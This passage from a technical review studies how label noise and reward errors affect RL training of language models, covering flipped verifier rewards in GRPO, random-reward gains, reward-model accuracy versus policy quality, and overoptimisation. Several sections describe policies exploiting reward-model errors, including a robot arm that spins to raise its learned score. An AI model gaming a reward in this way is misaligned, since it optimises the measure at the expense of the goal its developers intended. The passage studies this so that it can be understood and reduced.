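It also matters whether errors hit all the responses in a group together. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 374 Python problems, each with three unit tests, and measured reward on 90 other problems with the correct tests. In one set of runs, they reversed the test results for every response in a group. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the reward late in training stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without errors, and at 30% it fell by about two points. These estimates are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval at 20% that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. From 40% onwards, performance dropped substantially.

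Flipping individual responses or test results lowered the reward more than group-level flips did. At a flip rate of 10%, the best rewards were 0.864 and 0.854, compared with 0.900 for clean training and about 0.89 for group-level flips. A second model, GLM4-9B, showed a similar gap. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

GRPO's third step helps explain the gap. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A and changes nothing else. If this happens with probability ε, the average advantage is (1 − 2ε)A, exactly J times its original value. If every response in a group is right, the advantages stay at zero after a reversal because the rewards are still equal.

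If all eight responses are right but the verifier wrongly fails one, the group's standard deviation is no longer zero. The failed response gets an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven get 0.38 each. This penalizes a correct response more than an ordinary wrong answer would be penalized in a mixed group. The penalties cancel out over many such errors, but each one still moves the policy. As the policy improves, more of its groups will contain only right responses, and more of its updates will come from errors like this.

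Rad and colleagues analyse independent errors on single responses, and many experiments on noisy rewards inject the same kind. In *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues found that these errors reduced accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. The runs had a KL penalty and a fixed length. Gupta and Joshi point out that longer training might not close the gap under these conditions, because the penalty makes the policy settle short of the result it would reach with error-free rewards.

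It is the best available hint that the resting point exists in practice, but it isn't a clean test. The runs also omitted clipping, a standard safeguard against large updates, and restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about six points. A loss of accuracy doesn't show whether a model stayed near its reference model or moved somewhere worse.

### Random rewards that raise accuracy

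The strongest evidence against the idea that noise holds a model back comes from training on purely random rewards. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO and gave each response a 1 or a 0 by coin toss, so J was exactly 0. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen 21.4 points from a baseline of 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

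Reward probabilities from 0.001 to 0.7 all led to large improvements, though at different speeds. With a probability of 0, nothing changed, because when all rewards are equal, the advantages are all zero.

Another experiment by Shao and colleagues conflicts with the prediction for negative J. They selected problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded only responses that gave this wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 24.1 points. They suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning, and that a response needed a readable final answer to get any reward. If so, these systematic errors happened to favour useful habits, an effect J cannot capture.

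The coin-toss result is harder to explain, because random rewards don't favour any habit. But they can still move a policy a long way. In a group of 16 responses with coin-toss rewards, the average size of an advantage is 0.97, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier when half the responses are right. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, random rewards push the policy about as hard as correct ones. These pushes cancel on average, but in any single run they add up to a random walk, and without a KL penalty nothing pulls the policy back.

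A random walk should lower accuracy as often as it raises it. Researchers disagree about why some models improve instead.

#### Clipping

Shao and colleagues favour an explanation based on clipping. GRPO usually stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) beyond a limit such as 20%. With that limit, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while one at 60% can rise to 72%. A token at 90% can never reach the limit, because a 20% increase would take it above 100%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so the model drifts towards what it already tends to do.

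Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in its reasoning for 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and these answers were right much more often than the others. Training with random rewards raised the share to 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, they found no reliable improvement over 650 steps, though some runs improved by chance and others got worse. In their revised abstract of February 2026, they attribute the gains to clipping and warn that such gains need not reflect improvements in capability.

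Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and got the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping.

The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because, with random rewards, the ordinary part of the update averages out to zero over time, while a small push that always goes the same way accumulates. The improvement in the runs without clipping shows that clipping isn't necessary for a gain.

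#### Contamination

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the source of these figures, found that random rewards helped the Qwen model but either had little effect on Llama or made it worse. On a new benchmark that the models could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues saw a similar difference on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest more recent than the models' training data. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

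The starting score may also be misleading. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that it probably understates the untrained Qwen model's ability, because the prompt format didn't suit the model. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the team behind the random-reward result, reports that a meaningless prompt improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training. Much of the 21.4-point gain could therefore be ability that the default prompt had hidden.

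#### Model strength

Chen and colleagues argue that the strength of the model matters most. They calculate how much advantage correct responses lose when rewards are random instead of coming from a perfect verifier. For n correct responses in a group of G, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G, so it is smaller for a strong model that gets most responses right. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when half the responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

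Their experiments fit this pattern. A Llama model previously trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping. The run then became unstable, and accuracy dropped sharply. A smaller Qwen-Math model gained much less. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on harder contest problems, its accuracy fluctuated but improved little.

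The argument explains why random rewards do little harm to strong models, but not why they help. After the expected loss, correct responses have an average advantage of zero, so training doesn't push the policy to favour them. The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination either, because Chen and colleagues say both the original Llama model and its teacher showed signs of it on MATH-500.

#### Evidence from new problems

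In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems to avoid any the model had memorised. They trained snapshots of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. A snapshot from the end of general pre-training started at 2.5% accuracy and gained 79.5 points on average from correct rewards, but only 4.3 from random ones. A slightly later snapshot, taken after the developers began adding more task-focused data, started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points from random rewards. Because the problems were new, contamination can't fully explain that gain.

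Results varied widely around that average. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, and those four produced most of the gain. Across twelve snapshots from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with a gain of more than 10 points in only three. Random rewards seem to produce a random walk that sometimes reaches a much better policy, rather than dependable improvement.

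Mao and colleagues then trained both snapshots on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The later snapshot gained 4.5 points on average from one set of responses and 13.7 from another, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9. The accuracy of the responses can't explain this difference, because it was the same for both.

The prompt mattered as well. Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The best run overstates what random updates achieve on their own, because choosing it requires the correct answers, which the reward didn't use. Still, the contrast suggests that random updates improve a skill only when the prompt already brings it out.

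#### Does no information mean no movement?

When J is 0, the reward doesn't favour right answers, but the policy may still change. The competing explanations imply different effects for a KL penalty.

If clipping causes the gains, uninformative rewards still push the policy steadily towards what it already tends to do, and at J = 0 it settles close to, but not exactly at, the reference model. Rad and colleagues leave this push out of their equation because it is negligible when updates are small. A light KL penalty might not stop it. Raising the share of answers that contain code from 65% to 95.6%, with nothing else changed, produces a KL divergence of about 0.28. With β = 0.01, the penalty for that change is less than 0.003 reward points.

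If the gains come from a random walk, the KL penalty should pull the policy back towards the reference model on average, although single runs would still wander. Contamination and badly chosen prompts would make the accuracy gains partly illusory, but the policy would still have moved. Chen and colleagues copied Shao and colleagues' settings and trained without a KL penalty, so their runs can't show which prediction is right.

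## What do reward-model accuracy scores reveal about noise, and what do they miss?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its preference accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which it scores the evaluator's preferred response higher. Random guessing would get 50%. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on the margin between the scores, so random labelling errors could remove most of that margin and still leave the model with perfect accuracy.

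Errors in the test labels also lower the score, even for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. If 20% of the test labels are flipped at random, a reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly scores only 74%. Random flips pull every reward model's score towards 50% by the same factor, so they don't change which one looks best, but biased test labels can.

### Accuracy and confidence under label flips

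Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured how reward models' accuracy and confidence changed as label noise increased. They randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models based on language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy changed little until 30 to 40% of labels were flipped. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of labels flipped.

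| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These figures overstate how well the reward models held up, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a reward model's peak accuracy were 70%, keeping 95% of it would mean 66.5% accuracy and keeping 78.9% would mean 55%, while guessing would keep 71%. Most of the reward models still ranked pairs usefully, but Llama 2 on HH-RLHF had probably lost most of what it could learn from clean labels. The chat version may have held up better because its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

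Confidence changed much more consistently. In all four datasets and at every model size, the predicted probability that the preferred response was better moved closer to 50% as flips increased, which is direct evidence of shrinkage. Without added flips, some datasets produced more confident reward models than others, but heavy noise removed those differences. Predictions from HH-RLHF and LMSYS approached 50% at the lowest flip rates, and Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have contained more errors to begin with.

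The flips also improved calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, measured across groups of predictions with similar stated probabilities. On UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped.

That is less surprising if the original reward model was overconfident. Suppose it is 95% confident in its rankings of pairs that it ranks correctly only 75% of the time, a gap of 20 points. Flipping 30% of the labels would lower its confidence to about 68% and shrink the gap to 7 points, even though the reward model has learned nothing new about which response is better. If the 95% had been accurate, the same flips would have made calibration worse by 27 points.

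Noisy labels can make a system more cautious if it abstains when its confidence is low. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a method that lets an AI judge give a verdict only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The method uses labelled examples to set a threshold that should keep the judge's error rate below 10%. In tests with four judges and three benchmarks, randomly flipping some of those labels made the judges abstain more often, and their true error rate fell. With 20% of the labels flipped, many judges gave almost no verdicts.

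The collapse happens because, if 20% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge appears to make errors 20% of the time, so no threshold seems safe enough. This caution depends on the judge being able to abstain, but a reward model in ordinary RLHF has to score every response, however uncertain it is.

### From accuracy to a better policy

Developers use accuracy mainly to predict how good the trained policy will be. To test how well this works, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by flipping different shares of their training labels. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it. For each of the 90 combinations, they measured how much of the gain available from the true reward a policy achieved using the imperfect one.

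Policies were optimised against the reward models using either best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, without any training. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, was run without a KL penalty. The rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and the achieved gain was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies.

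Shrinking margins between scores help explain why accuracy predicts results better for best-of-n sampling than for PPO. Best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest score, which depends only on the order of the scores, so the choice stays the same if all the margins shrink. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. PPO also responds to the size of the margins, which accuracy doesn't measure.

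The more recent *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) shows the same contrast. On most questions, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-n sampling on seven other tasks. The team also trained policies with PPO using 17 reward models. Those with very low scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. High-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all if they had a different base model from the policy's.

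One part of this benchmark does depend on the size of margins. For questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, it tests whether the gap in scores between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Shrinking all margins by the same proportion would not change the result. But random flips compress large margins more than small ones, so heavy noise could lower this part of the score even if every right answer still ranked above every wrong one.

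*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of training runs, which used 13 reward models to train each of four small language models. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The paper's explanation is that some ranking errors affect training more than others. If a reward model misranks two responses that both score below the policy's average, its accuracy falls, but training will usually make both less likely anyway. Errors about responses the policy almost never gives also have little effect.

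Some reward-model errors even help training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the policy starts out producing the mediocre response much more often than the best one, training with the true reward first concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with a single prompt, the time saved can be arbitrarily large. A modified accuracy measure that ignores errors on low-scoring responses usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with those results also stayed below 0.4.

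Accuracy also gives near-ties the same weight as large differences in quality. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained models with labels marking which of two preferences is stronger. One way of choosing these comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 8 percentage points over the nearest standard method. The gain came mostly from weak preferences, and accuracy on strong ones fell. Another way of choosing them gave lower accuracy but better responses.

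Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report the clearest case of more accurate reward models producing worse policies, in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They trained T5 language models of three sizes to answer questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. This is weak evidence that noisy labels can help, because they varied accuracy by training the reward models for different numbers of steps, without adding label errors. The reward models used to evaluate the final policies were also only 70 to 78% accurate, so evaluation errors may explain some of the paradox.

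Moderate accuracy didn't consistently keep the policy closer to the reference model. With the smallest T5 model, the best reward model for relevance led to a lower KL divergence than the most accurate one, but the best ones for factuality and completeness led to a higher divergence. For relevance and completeness, the best reward models also gave more variable rewards, a property that accuracy does not measure.

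### Reward variance and the speed of learning

The reward variance of a prompt is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues write it as

reward variance = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

where y and y′ are two responses drawn independently from the policy. In other words, it is half the average squared margin, and this connects it to label noise. If random flips multiply every margin by 1 − 2ε, they multiply the variance by (1 − 2ε)². At a flip rate of 0.2, 36% of the variance is left, and at 0.4 only 4%.

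Low variance slows training because a policy learns from differences between rewards. If all its likely responses get nearly the same score, there is little reason to favour one over another. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

This holds for both the true reward and the reward used in training. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly later.

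The bound on training time is 1.4 times as high at a flip rate of 0.2 and 2.9 times as high at 0.4. The actual delay can be longer. Without a KL penalty, multiplying all rewards by 0.6 multiplies every gradient by 0.6, so simple gradient training takes 1.7 times as long at a flip rate of 0.2, and five times as long at 0.4. Common optimisers such as Adam partly offset this slowdown because they scale each update by the size of recent gradients.

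Razin and colleagues also prove that training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The accurate model ranks all likely responses correctly but gives them nearly identical scores. The inaccurate model scores one excellent response far above the rest but ranks almost all the other pairs wrongly. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every response.

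To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a strong existing reward model standing in for the true reward. They compared five ordinary reward models with a compressed version of the true reward, which kept every ranking but put the scores closer together.

| Training reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59% to 66% |
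| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the ordinary reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the compressed version was included. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

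A reward model's variance affects how fast a policy changes, but its accuracy still affects the direction of that change. In another experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but without a corresponding rise in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. With long enough training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off earlier and could fall, an effect called overoptimisation. More accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

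A single accuracy score also applies only to the responses used to measure it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a two-dimensional toy example in which a reward model was accurate on the starting policy's outputs but quickly became less accurate as the policy changed.

### When normalisation cancels the shrinkage

Many training set-ups rescale rewards, as GRPO does when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so label noise need not slow learning. If label noise multiplies every margin by 0.6, it also multiplies the standard deviation by 0.6, and the division restores the original advantages. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes this division as an adaptive step size. Rescaling a whole reward model to a standard spread also removes uniform shrinkage. Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale,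 so their experiments don't test uniform shrinkage directly.

A noisy verifier, by contrast, makes a new random error on each response, and these errors add to the spread of the group's rewards. A reward model's scores already include the labelling errors, and if the errors only shrink those scores, dividing by the standard deviation can undo the shrinkage completely.

In practice, a reward model's scores also contain error, and the division enlarges that error as it restores the margins. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. Suppose the standard deviation of true quality is 1 with clean labels and shrinks when labels are flipped, while the standard deviation of the noise stays at 0.5. The table shows how strongly each part then affects an update.

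| Flip rate | Quality, not normalised | Noise, not normalised | Quality, normalised | Noise, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

Without normalisation, updates shrink as labels get worse. Normalisation keeps them the same size, but noise makes up a growing share of them, so the policy becomes differently wrong rather than more conservative.

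*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a similar result for GRPO. For a given amount of noise, the minimum squared error of a prompt's update is inversely proportional to its reward variance. If flips shrink all margins by the same proportion, this minimum becomes 2.8 times as high at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as high at 0.4. The number of comparisons robust DPO needs grows by the same factors, because it also has to scale up a weakened signal.

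Experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* support the idea that the division can do harm. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on a reward model's scores, leaving out the division raised its win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative writing test. Leaving it out made little difference in mathematics, where an automatic checker gave rewards with almost no noise.

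Normalisation removes differences in the scale of rewards but not in the shape of their distribution. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that deliberately changes the shape. It keeps the average reward and never reverses a ranking, but pushes most scores to the highest or lowest possible value. GRPO training was faster with the adjusted rewards. Applying such a method to a reward model trained on noisy labels could remove much of the restraint that shrinkage had provided.

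### Why win rates fall while accuracy holds

Label noise looks more harmful when we judge the policy instead of the reward model. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and to act as a helpful assistant. They took the correct preferences from an 11-billion-parameter reward model, corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, and trained with DPO at β = 0.5. They then measured how often the trained policy's responses scored higher than the reference model's under that reward model, repeating each experiment five to ten times.

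When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, a rise of 10 percentage points in the noise rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same rise could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% with 45% of the labels wrong, but fell below 50% when the labels were completely random.

Gao and colleagues compared random flips with two other kinds of noise. One made evaluators less reliable on close pairs, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the other added normally distributed errors to the correct reward scores. At the same noise rate, all three did similar damage. Removing the pairs with the least certain preferences helped with the other two kinds, whose errors cluster on close pairs, but not with random flips, which are equally likely on every pair. Gao and colleagues used the correct reward scores to identify the uncertain pairs, so a developer without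 those scores would probably gain less.

These results conflict less with those of Shen and colleagues than they seem to, because shrinkage alone can produce both. Suppose the true rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and β is 0.5. The closed-form solution for KL-penalised training then shifts the whole distribution up by four standard deviations. If flips multiply every margin by 1 − 2ε, they multiply this shift by the same factor.

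| Flip rate | Reward-model accuracy | Shift in standard deviations | Win rate against the reference model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.0 | 99.8% | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 3.2 | 99% | 5.1 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 2.4 | 96% | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 1.6 | 87% | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.8 | 71% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

This calculation assumes unlimited data and understates how much large margins shrink. Still, the calculated win rate falls slowly at first and then by 21 points between flip rates of 0.4 and 0.5, much as Gao and colleagues found. At low noise, the policy is so much better than the reference model that losing part of its improvement hardly changes its win rate. Comparing it with a policy trained on clean labels, as Luo and colleagues did, reveals the loss at much lower flip rates.

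Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty (a larger β) generally didn't help, and with random flips in the summarisation task it sometimes made the results worse. It should have helped if noise did harm mainly by pushing the policy too far. These results also fit the idea that the noise had already held the policy back too much.

But shrinkage cannot explain the result with completely random labels. If shrinkage were the only effect, the policy would stay at the reference model and win half the time. A win rate below 50% means the policy moved and got worse, probably because DPO fitted chance patterns in a limited set of labels. Some of the damage at lower noise rates may have the same cause, but neither accuracy nor the win rate can show how much comes from fitting chance patterns and how much from learning too little.

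## Does random noise stay random once a reward model has learned from it?

Random labelling errors become fixed errors once a reward model has fitted them. The derivation of shrinkage assumes unlimited data, so that flipped labels on similar comparisons average out. But in real datasets, many kinds of response appear only a few times, and flips among so few labels may not average out.

Suppose that ending a recipe with a list of sources makes it better, but only five comparisons in the dataset test this. A faithful evaluator would favour the recipe with sources in all five. At a flip rate of 0.2, the chance that three or more of the five labels flip, so that the majority favours the worse recipe, is about 6%. At 0.4, the chance is 32%. With 50 comparisons and a flip rate of 0.2, the chance of a wrong majority is less than one in a million. If a dataset had 1,000 rare features like this one,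 each tested five times at a flip rate of 0.2, the majority of labels would be wrong for about 58 of them.

A reward model fitted to these labels will underrate recipes with sources every time. A noisy verifier's mistakes cancel out over a long run, but the reward model makes the same mistake each time and training reinforces it, so the labeller's random errors end up biasing the policy.

### How quickly more data removes the errors

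Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the damage for robust DPO, which removes the shrinkage and so leaves mainly these chance errors. With high probability, the average true reward of the trained policy falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of adjustable parameters in the policy, and ε is the flip rate. Adding parameters leaves more room for chance patterns, and adding comparisons reduces it. The bound is 1.7 times as high as with clean labels at ε = 0.2, and five times as high at ε = 0.4. Because n is under a square root, the number of comparisons needed to make up for the noise grows with the square of these factors, reaching 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

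The proof assumes that the developer knows the flip rate and that each response's log-probability is linear in the parameters, apart from normalisation. For neural networks in general, the bound on the parameters' error has an extra term that more data does not remove.

The expression also omits a coverage constant, which is larger when the trained policy varies its responses in ways that the reference model rarely did. The compared responses come from the reference model, so the labels contain little information about anything it seldom wrote, and a policy that produces such responses depends on the least reliable part of what it has learned.

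Im and Li find the same dependence on the flip rate using a different method. When examples with opposite preferences are hard to tell apart, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². They tested this on two sets of attitude questions, and accuracy held up at higher flip rates on the set whose opposing examples were about 3.6 times as far apart in the model's internal representation.

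### Choosing the best score also chooses errors

Errors that average zero still do harm, because training a policy to score highly favors responses that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a policy generates 16 responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect reward model would pick a response whose quality is on average 1.77 above the mean. The noisy scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the winning score is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of that 2.5, and the chosen response's true quality is only 1.25 above the mean.

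This is regressional Goodhart, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes to an imperfect correlation between a measure and the goal behind it. The name combines regression to the mean with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. *Embedded Agency* says this form seems the easiest to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. In the example, the correction is to halve every score, which gives the right expected value for the winner but doesn't change which response wins.

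A reward model gives the same response the same score each time, so scoring the winner again doesn't reveal the problem, as it would if the second score had a new error.

When errors are normally distributed, selecting responses by score is inefficient but still worthwhile. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses instead of 16 raises the true gain from 1.25 to 2.3. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same model, a goal plus an error, and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect with normally distributed errors. But if extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that are not independent of quality.

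A reward model with a few badly fitted labels could plausibly make small errors on most responses and huge errors on a few. Suppose it is exactly right about 999 responses in 1,000 and overrates the remaining one by ten standard deviations. Choosing the best of 16 responses then gives a true gain of 1.7 standard deviations on average, and choosing the best of 100 gives 2.3. A group of 1,000 will probably contain an overrated response, so the average gain falls to 1.4.

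### Overoptimisation

The same rise and fall appears when developers optimise language models against a learned reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, measured it by letting a "gold" reward model stand in for human evaluators. The gold model labelled the comparisons, other reward models learned from those labels, and the gold model then judged the policies optimised against them. As the KL divergence from the starting policy grew, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

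R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. On this curve, the gold reward returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. Leaving out the separate reward model therefore does not prevent overoptimization.

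These experiments show the effects of an imperfect reward, but they don't isolate the effect of label noise. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) offers a more direct comparison. Adding 15% label noise to the training data of a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model lowered the gold reward for every training algorithm tested. The drop could come from learning too little, from exploiting the reward model's errors, or from both. Exploited errors probably explain part of it, because the paper's own method, designed to counter overoptimisation, still did better than the others on the noisy reward model.

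The amount of preference data limits how far optimisation can usefully go. In a simplified model, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that the true gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The policy can do no better than pick the best of them.

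If p is one in 1,000, the data limit is about 6.4 with 300,000 comparisons and 1.9 with 3,000. A policy that moves beyond this limit has no more information to use and risks optimising for errors.

The limit is the same for error-free labels and for labels with ordinary Bradley-Terry disagreement, although disagreement makes it harder to reach. The proof that a policy can come close to the limit relies on comparing each response with many others, which averages out the disagreement. In the paper's experiment, each response appeared in only one comparison, so the reward model had to average across similar responses instead. The reward models still followed nearly the same trend with noisy labels, but they trained on their data only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise single labels.

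### When noise meets irrelevant features

Robot simulations provide some of the clearest evidence that noise can push a policy further away. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on comparisons between simulated robot movements. In one task, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. The true reward was known, so the researchers could generate labels with or without errors. The reward model's inputs also included distractors, features such as joint angles that don't affect the true reward.

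Noisy preferences hardly changed the reward models' test accuracy, but the robots trained with those models performed far worse, especially when the reward models also saw distractors. For the feeding task with distractors, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the learned reward and the true one on the reward model's training data and on the trained robot's movements. A distance of zero means the two rewards are equivalent.

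| | Error-free preferences | Noisy preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from true reward, on training data | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| Distance from true reward, on the robot's later movements | 0.130 | 0.164 |
| KL divergence between training data and later movements | 4.7 | 13.2 |

The reward model trained on noisy preferences was closer to the truth on its own training data, where a developer would check it, and further from the truth where the robot ended up. The robot also diverged much further from the training data, whereas a safety buffer would have kept it closer. Without distractors, noise raised this divergence only from 7.0 to 8.0.

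Distractors probably make noise worse by giving the reward model a way to fit wrong labels. If the better movement gets the wrong label, no relevant feature can explain that label, but an irrelevant one, such as a joint angle, may match it by chance. The robot can then raise its score by changing that angle.

More data didn't help. In one comparison, performance was worse with the large dataset than with the medium one, even though noisy evaluators mislabelled similar shares of the two (2.9% and 2.7%). This does not contradict the √(d/n) bound, which requires good coverage, because more comparisons of ordinary movements add little information about the unusual ones that reinforcement learning discovers.

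The results are limited evidence about language models because the robots learned without a reference model to stay close to, and the reward models were small networks. In a different task, noise raised the divergence with the medium dataset but lowered it slightly with the large one. Some tasks also failed without any noise, so noise aggravated an existing weakness. In a task where the robot had to reach a target, a reward model trained on error-free preferences had 97% test accuracy, but the robot trained with it learned to spin its arm very fast and succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward.

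### Do reward models memorise wrong labels?

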